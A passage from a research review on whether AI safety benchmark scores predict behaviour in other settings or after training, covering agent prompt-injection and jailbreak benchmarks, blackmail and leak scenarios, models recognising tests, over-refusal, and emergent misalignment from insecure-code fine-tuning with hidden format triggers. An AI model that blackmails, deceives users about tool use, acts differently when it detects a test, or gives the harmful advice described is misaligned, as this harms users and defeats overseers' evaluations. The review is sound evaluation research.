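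This reply defends the individual tests well, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to run fewer of them. If bias has several parts that vary independently, a good result on one part can't be used to predict results on the others, however well the tests are made. The developer would have to test each part separately, even though they are all called bias.

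## Whether safety scores from one setting predict behaviour in another

The correlations between safety tests described so far come almost entirely from models answering questions. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can fail in other ways, and a developer choosing a model to use as an agent may want to rely on a single safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another as that score. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers.

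| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What earns a good score | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Read 571 records of agents at work and label each safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Continue a task after a tool returns text with planted instructions | Not following those instructions | 22 |
| AgentDojo | The same, in a simulated workplace chat system | Not following those instructions | 5 |
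| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful requests that need tools | Completing little or none of the task | 19 |

In R-Judge the model judges someone else's actions, while the other benchmarks test what the model does itself. The scoring rules also differ. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.69 without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones, and five of the 21 real models scored lower. For most comparisons Wang and colleagues therefore use specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe.

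AgentHarm has a different weakness, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three widely run tests. Yet it refused fewer than one in ten AgentHarm requests in the tool experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues. The two studies used different instructions, but much of the model's good score probably came from attempting harmful tasks and failing.

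### Different rankings of the same 18 models

AgentDojo had too few models for a useful comparison. The other tests ranked the same 18 models quite differently, as these five show. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
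| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. Across all the models with scores on both tests in each pair, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Noise from the choice of test items is unlikely to explain these disagreements, because when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half at random, the two halves ranked the models almost identically.

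### How seven models produced a false trade-off

R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of 0.02 across 18 models. Early in the project, the correlation across seven models was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that recognised harmless behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU scores also shrank as models were added, from 0.85 across the first nine to 0.16 across 20.

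Small samples often produce strong correlations by chance. If two tests are unrelated, their correlation across seven models will be 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. With 18 models, this happens only about 3% of the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models in their data, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation that strong.

The risk of finding strong correlations by chance grows with the number of tests. Eight tests form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were unrelated, an analyst with seven models should expect about seven pairs to have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Roughly half would be positive, and the analyst could easily mistake them for skill clusters.

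The estimate is very uncertain, even with 18 models. The 95% interval around 0.02 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.48, and removing a single developer's models gave estimates from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer. Wang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the three safety scores and two capability scores. Parallel analysis of the ranks kept no components, and AgentHarm's weight changed sign when they left out Meta's models. They therefore make no claim about a latent factor.

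### Partial correlation and the effect of capability

Partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that two safety scores owe to capability. It works like the earlier adjustment for model size, but also covers cases where capability affects the two scores to different degrees. If A and B are two scores and C is capability, the partial correlation is

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

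In the earlier example, BBQ and a new safety test correlated at 0.72 only because each correlated with reasoning at 0.85, so their partial correlation controlling for reasoning is zero. If they had correlated at 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.28.

Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version, in which they predicted each model's rank on A and on B from its capability rank, then correlated the prediction errors. Their capability score averages MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning but not tool use, so the correlation could still reflect differences in skill with tools.

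They compared the safety scores with results on three other tests: how often a model succeeded at 40 customer-service tasks, how often it avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in 100 decisions set in fictional scenarios, and how often it refused 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks.

| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Refusal under jailbreaks |
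|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and refusal under jailbreaks is the only adjusted correlation in the table that chance would be unlikely to produce. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, AgentHarm with tools and the jailbreak test in text. AgentHarm scores predict about half the variance in models' adjusted ranks on the jailbreak test, but only about 2% of the variance in their adjusted ranks for avoiding blackmail and leaks.

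The correlation of 0.72 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers instead of single models. It also excludes two models that had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be 0.46 and the interval would include zero. The result does not seem to come from some models refusing everything, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with refusal of harmless prompts (−0.01 across 17 models).

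The other figures are too uncertain to show that no relationship exists. With 18 models, the study had about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and the chance reached 80% only for correlations of 0.62 or more. The interval for the 0.13 correlation runs from −0.39 to 0.59. Even the difference between 0.72 and 0.13 is borderline, with an interval from 0.00 to 1.10.

The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models, from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. Models of similar capability behaved very differently. On a scale where 1 means always avoiding blackmail and leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in ranks on this test and more than half on the jailbreak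 test, although each developer contributed only a few models.

### Agreement among newer models

Results for newer models are similar, with one serious complication. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

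Agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically, and it averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 12 models never followed the planted instructions.

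The AgentDojo scores may be reversed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the planted instructions in InjecAgent but, according to the published scores, all of them in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider this a real weakness of models that follow instructions well, and note that AgentDojo ranks models consistently across its own workspaces. But the rankings would be just as consistent if the scale had been reversed by mistake. In that case, AgentDojo's correlation with ODCV-Bench would be 0.53 instead of −0.53, and the four tests would agree considerably better. Someone should check the direction of the scale before citing the low W as proof that agent-safety tests disagree.

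Models ranked similarly across the banking, travel, workplace chat and office settings. Kendall's τ between pairs of settings ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, which means that two settings put about 88% to 96% of model pairs in the same order. The settings use different tools and data, but the threat and the scoring method are the same.

Chat tests with the same label and a similar design do not always produce correlated scores. Deniz and colleagues compared models' refusal scores on their newly generated prompts with scores on two older refusal tests and found correlations of 0.61 and 0.68. For over-refusal, however, scores on the new prompts had a correlation of −0.16 with scores on XSTest, although both tests contain harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

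### From chat to agents

As described earlier, a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues changed the setting in steps, which helps show where the prediction fails. They first added instructions written for an agent but no tools, then showed the model the tools but asked for an answer in words, and finally told it to use the tools. The table gives the rank correlation between refusal rates at each step and at the last one, calculated from their published rates for eight models.

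| Setting | Correlation with refusal when told to use tools |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.24 |
| Agent instructions, no tools | 0.14 |
| Tools visible, answer requested in words | 0.86 |

A developer could apparently learn a lot by testing a model with the tools present, but very little by telling a chat model that it is an agent. Part of the jump may come from scoring, because the researchers detected compliance from tool calls when tools were present and used a language model as judge when they weren't. With only eight models, all three figures could also have large errors.

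Behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Gupta and colleagues found that, under a neutral prompt, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-7B each made an unsafe tool call on 25% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. After the researchers added safety reminders, Gemma's share fell to 3% but Mistral's fell only to 23%. In the six frontier models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, the wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 to 57 percentage points.

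Differences in how often models use tools complicate these comparisons. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. In runs with at least one tool call, the rates for all six models were between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mostly tool avoidance. That may be too harsh, since making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate control runs.

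Weak agents can also look safe because they can't finish their tasks. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined eight models operating phones. General skill at phone use correlated at 0.91 with how well a model avoided failures at safety-critical moments, but at only 0.24 with the study's conditional safety score.

Even two agents built on the same model can behave differently. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, placed four GPT models in five harnesses, the prompts and software that turn a model into a scientific agent. They gave each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests and counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests without a harness. It failed on 2% and 4% in two harnesses, and on 20%, 24% and 72% in the other three. GPT-6-Luna failed no more often in any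 harness than without one.

The harness could also reverse which of two models was more resistant to an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 56% of requests and GPT-5.5 on 2%. Inside a harness called CACTUS, GPT-5.2 failed on 36% and GPT-5.5 on 60%, so a developer who chose GPT-5.5 for its score without a harness would have ended up with the less resistant agent. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes, and their requests cover only one area of chemistry.

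### From tests to deployment

Evidence about real use is much scarcer. Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and report that researchers have not validated the results against data on real incidents. Only five of the benchmarks run in a live or containerised environment, which is closer to real software than a simple simulation. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found no clear view of how to deal with persistent threats to external validity (how far results hold outside the test).

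The best direct comparison is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model the same way.

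They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The existing tests were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This comparison is limited to disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the existing tests don't cover the other categories. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

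Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some misbehaviours are far more common than others, so a forecast can reach a high correlation just by predicting that rare ones will stay rare. A harder test is whether the forecast is more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no more accurate on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those.

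The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the change in users' conversations between models mattered much less.

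Outsiders can't use private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. In a separate WildChat analysis on its alignment blog, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11. This accuracy is enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

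Ordinary tests may predict poorly partly because models can recognise them. When GPT-5.2 was asked whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, but recognition alone doesn't prove that it does.

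All of these deployment results come from one company's models, and nearly all from chat. The graders measure how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm results. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

The most informative existing score for the developer with a banking assistant is therefore one that measures the same behaviour in a test with similar tools, instructions and surrounding software. A good AgentHarm result is reasonable evidence that a model will also resist jailbreaks in chat, but poor evidence that the assistant will ignore instructions planted in a customer's email. Benchmark developers nevertheless classify both AgentHarm and tests for planted instructions as "agent safety".

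## Why scores that move together need not respond together to training

Most of the evidence so far compares different models, so it concerns predictive transfer. A mitigation changes one model, and a high correlation between two tests across models does not guarantee that the mitigation will improve both.

Suppose tests A and B both depend on a shared ability g, and each also depends on an ability of its own, a or b:

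A = g + a

B = g + b

Across models, g has a variance of 4, a and b each have a variance of 1, and the three are unrelated. Each score then has a variance of 5 and the two scores have a covariance of 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8.

Suppose a model is average on both tests and training raises its score on A by 2. If the training raised g by 2, the score on B also rises by 2. If it raised a by 2, the score on B doesn't change. An evaluator who relied on the correlation would predict a rise of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in B, which is wrong in both cases. Adding more models to the table wouldn't help, because the correlation across models is 0.8 whichever ability the training changes.

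The trained model wouldn't look unusual. Among models that score 2 above average on A, the mean B score is 1.6 above average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. A model whose B score hadn't moved would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the B score predicted from its A score.

With more tests of the same kind, factor analysis would recover g and give each test a loading of 0.89 on it. That loading describes how much a score would rise if g rose, but not whether a particular kind of training raises g. If g mostly reflects how much text a model learned from in pretraining, a few thousand refusal examples may hardly affect it.

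### The same problem in psychology

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing. People who type faster tend to make fewer errors, because good typists are both fast and accurate. But a person forced to type faster makes more errors. A researcher who only compared typists would get the direction of this effect wrong.

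In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that statistical results about differences between people (interindividual variation) apply to changes within one person (intraindividual variation), and vice versa, only if the process is ergodic. An ergodic process must be stationary, which rules out a trend in a person's scores over time, and homogeneous, meaning that the same statistical model describes everyone. If either condition fails, even the number of factors can differ between the two kinds of variation. Molenaar and Campbell write in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions.

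Language models in training fail the first condition, because training is meant to produce a trend. They probably fail the second too, since companies use different data and methods. Strictly, Molenaar's conditions concern scores that vary over time without intervention. A mitigation is a deliberate change, so the typing example is the closer parallel.

Comparisons between individuals can still be useful. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing people. They recommend developing a formal theory of the underlying process and testing its predictions about both differences between individuals and changes within them. For language models, such a theory would have to specify what the general factor is and which kinds of training change it.

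### Training on one skill and testing others

Experiments on capability training test intervention transfer directly, by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of each kind, calculated from the published scores.

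| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Non-reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both raised mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but non-reasoning scores rose by 7.5 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 24.6 with imitation. The correlation between mathematics and non-reasoning scores across any given set of models is a single number, so it could not have predicted both results.

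Answer format probably explains some of the fall. On a yes-or-no hallucination test, the imitation-trained model scored 2.3%, far below chance, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that transfer depends mainly on whether a model learns from its own outputs, and that this also holds for supervised training.

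Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer from reinforcement learning. They compared 18 published models with their versions from before this training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Three models trained on code with the same recipe, at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, changed in accuracy by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points outside coding.

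The published models differed in many ways, so the team also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. None had a significant overall gain outside its own domain, although mathematics training improved coding and knowledge training improved mathematics. The effect also depended on the starting model. Mathematics training lowered accuracy in the other domains by 1.8 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but raised it by 1.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

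### Transfer is often stronger in one direction

The correlation between two tests is symmetric, but the effects of training need not be. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table shows the gain in percentage points on each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
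|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, while mathematics training raised the logic score by 9.0. Excluding cases where the training and test domains match, the choice of test alone accounts for about 83% of the variance in the gains. After training on any other domain, mathematics scores rose by 18 to 24 points and puzzle scores by 2 to 4. A correlation gives a pair of domains the same value in both directions, and any measure that does this could account for at most 19% of the variance.

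Low starting scores explain part of this pattern. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The base model scored about 10%, and after mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below guessing. The model must often have failed to give a valid answer, so some of the gain could come from learning to answer in the right form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) similarly reports that its base model scored 13% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, largely because it did not follow the required answer template.

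*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in six domains and at two model sizes. Mathematics, coding and science improved readily after training in other domains, while logic, predicting what a program does, and answering questions about tables improved mainly after training in the same domain. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three domains well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. They continued each run until accuracy levelled off, to make it less likely that the gains came only from learning to follow instructions.

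Even within one domain, the choice of training problems can change what transfers. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set, scores were 5.9 points higher on a difficult mathematics competition but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a basic coding test.

The effect also depends on what the model has already learned. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, mathematics training raised the base model's GPQA score by 9.0 points but lowered the score of a model already trained on science by 12.9 points. A mitigation tested on a base model may therefore have a different effect, possibly in the opposite direction, on the finished product.

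Training can also transfer to tasks that look quite different from the training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, such as reviewing a company's software subscriptions. None involved programming, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 5.8 points. The share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests on its code also nearly doubled. The researchers suggest that the training strengthened general habits, such as keeping track of the main goal and checking the result.

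*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), written by employees of Surge AI, which sells training data, describes the link to these habits as a hypothesis. It also says that the gain comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals.

### Forgetting has a simple structure

Even if correlations across models are a poor guide to training effects, the effects could have a factor structure of their own. The best evidence concerns forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge during fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-7B on 85 tasks. They then measured how much worse each copy had become at predicting each of about 140,000 documents of the kind the model was pretrained on. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

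They then approximated the table with a small number of components, much as factor analysis does with scores. With one component, the forgetting of document j after task i is

z_ij = α_i × β_j

where α_i describes how much task i causes the model to forget in general and β_j describes how easily it forgets document j. If this fitted perfectly, the model would forget the same documents most whichever task it learned. Each further component adds another product of this kind, which allows different tasks to affect different documents.

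One component explained more than half the variance, and three explained at least 69%. In a table of unrelated numbers this size, three would explain only about 4%. Using this structure, Jin and Ren could measure forgetting on just 30 documents for a new task and estimate it for the rest by comparing the new task with earlier ones.

Jin and Ren tried to predict forgetting from the similarity between a task and a document, but none of their measures, including similarity of wording and of the model's internal representations, had a correlation with forgetting stronger than 0.1. An evaluator who assumes that a mitigation will mainly affect similar-looking tasks could therefore be badly wrong.

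These components come from training experiments, so they are the right kind of evidence about how interventions transfer. But they describe losses in predicting text, and changes in those losses may not match changes in benchmark scores. Newer models also needed more components for an equally good fit. Finally, the experiments don't show that the components match the factors an analyst would find by comparing models.

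### Reasons to expect agreement or disagreement

Correlated scores may respond together to training if they depend on the same internal mechanism. For example, if models use the same mechanism to check their work in mathematics and coding, those with a better version will do well on both, so the scores will correlate. Training that improves the mechanism will then raise both scores. The office-work result and the simple structure of forgetting both fit this account.

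Benchmark scores may move together because companies with more computing power and better data improve many separate skills at once. Refusal training on a finished model does not change these causes of the correlation, since the model's size and pretraining data stay the same.

One way to separate the two accounts is to compare models of the same size that differ only in their training data. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (*The Magic Correlations*, 2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then correlated scores on 20 benchmarks across the mixtures. The average correlation between science benchmarks was 0.24 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.50 for models with 1 billion. The average correlation between commonsense benchmarks was negative at both sizes, so a mixture that raised scores on one commonsense benchmark tended to lower them on others.

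This is weak evidence that scale produces much of the agreement between benchmarks. With nine mixtures, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the rise in the science figure suggests that skills may become more closely linked as models grow.

Epoch AI describes the same dispute as one between a "deep" world, with one underlying ability, and a "contingent" world, with many independent ones. It notes that benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. It considers companies' heavy spending on specialised training environments stronger evidence for the contingent world than the uneven profile of Claude models is. But companies might spend this money even if each environment improved many other skills.

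Training experiments are more informative here because they change one skill at a time, and their results are mixed. In the table from Yang and colleagues, the mathematics results suggest that training can improve some skills together, apart from whatever share of the gains comes from answer format, while the puzzle results suggest that other skills rise together only because developers work on all of them. The general factor may therefore combine both kinds of skill.

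In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the effects of training from existing models, without retraining any. They analysed more than 1,500 leaderboard models and treated the base model as a common cause of the scores. They inferred a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics, which implies that better instruction following should improve mathematics, but not the reverse.

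In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed the instruction-following score on IFEval (69.2% to 70.0%), as the chain implies. However, it raised the GPQA score by 15 points, which is hard to explain if mathematics is only the end of the chain. The inference also depends on accounting for every common cause. If developers who work on instruction following also tend to add mathematics data, the scores could suggest a causal link that doesn't exist.

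### How to test whether factors predict transfer

No published study seems to have compared a table of transfer effects with the factor structure of the same tasks. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets, tested each version on ten tasks, and reduced the results to four components that explain about 75% of the variance. Because all the versions come from one base model, the components describe how training effects group together. The study does not analyze how independently developed models differ on the same tasks.

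The results suggest that such a comparison would have to rule out the effects of answer length and label mix. Training on code raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, while training on arithmetic raised it by only 3.6. Krishna and colleagues think answer length helps explain this, because the code answers were closer in length to GSM8K's. When they raised the share of negative examples in a set of product reviews from about 20% to 50%, the trained model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77% to 58%.

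A direct test would use about 20 tasks. Researchers would first extract factors from the scores of many models, excluding relatives of the model they planned to train. They would then train several copies of one base model on each task separately and test every copy on all the tasks. With 20 tasks, this gives 380 pairs of different training and test tasks.

The factor map predicts transfer between two tasks from how similar their loadings are. A natural measure of similarity is the correlation the factors imply between the tasks. In the earlier example with chat tests C1 and C2 and tool tests T1 and T2, this correlation is 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.4 between a chat test and a tool test. The simplest prediction is that training on C1 will improve T1 half as much as it improves C2, measured in standard deviations across models.

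The factor map would have to predict better than three simpler baselines:

- how similar the text of the two tasks is
- whether the tasks share an answer format and a typical answer length
- how much each test improves on average after training on other tasks

The last baseline is necessary because it did so well in the table from Yang and colleagues. It also captures much of the asymmetry that similarity of loadings can't represent. Researchers should score the predictions on tasks that weren't used to fit them, because results that share a training task or a test are not independent. They should also repeat the comparison with factors adjusted for model size and release date. If the adjusted factors predicted transfer better, that would suggest the original ones partly reflected scale.

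If similarity of loadings added nothing to these baselines, a developer would have no reason to expect a mitigation that works on one dataset to work on the rest of its cluster. The experiment would take only 60 short training runs on a small model, three for each of 20 tasks. But a positive result for capabilities would not show that the same holds for safety training, which may change a model in different ways.

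## Whether safety training and its failures spread across kinds of task

Researchers have trained models on one kind of safety task and tested them on others. The results show how far the effects of training spread, and we can look at what differs between the tasks they reach and the tasks they don't. The difference may be the skill involved, the format of the task, or how the model represents the situation, such as whether it represents its own behavior as deceiving the user.

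### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts contained cues from coding. The effect varied between models and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

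In the original study, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must come from the requests. The researchers suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody asked for it.

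### Cues from the training data

Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, including mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

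| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would conclude that mixing had solved the problem. The topic of a question can have the same effect as its format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

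Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python format, still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. With the instruction as the system prompt, the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters",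 also brought the persona back at substantial rates, so the trigger here seems to be the instructions' shared wording rather than their meaning. A different inoculation prompt gave a much narrower trigger, so this result may not be typical.

These cues are a problem for validation by cluster because a model can behave differently on two versions of the same question, one with the cue and one without. An evaluator could run every refusal benchmark in a cluster and still miss the misalignment if all of them use plain questions.

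### Which misbehaviours change together

A mitigation or a harmful dataset may also change some kinds of behaviour more than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and wrong advice about cars, careers, finance and law. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For comparison, they trained models on harmless versions of the data.

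They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise from 70% to 82% is a shift of 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. The table shows the average shifts.

| Behaviour | After harmful data | After harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
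| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to humanity | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive language | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

All eight misbehaviours increased after harmful training, by amounts that varied between models. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions explained about 60% of the variance in the models' profiles across the eight misbehaviours, and 28% of the variance in deception alone. Two fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, while chance in the choice of test items would produce a gap of about 0.07.

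Some of that 60% probably reflects how easily each model changes. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose architecture may have limited the effect of the fine-tuning method. Analysing models that change easily together with models that barely change makes all the misbehaviours look related, much as including models of very different sizes raises the correlations between capabilities. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so some differences between profiles could be due to chance in training.

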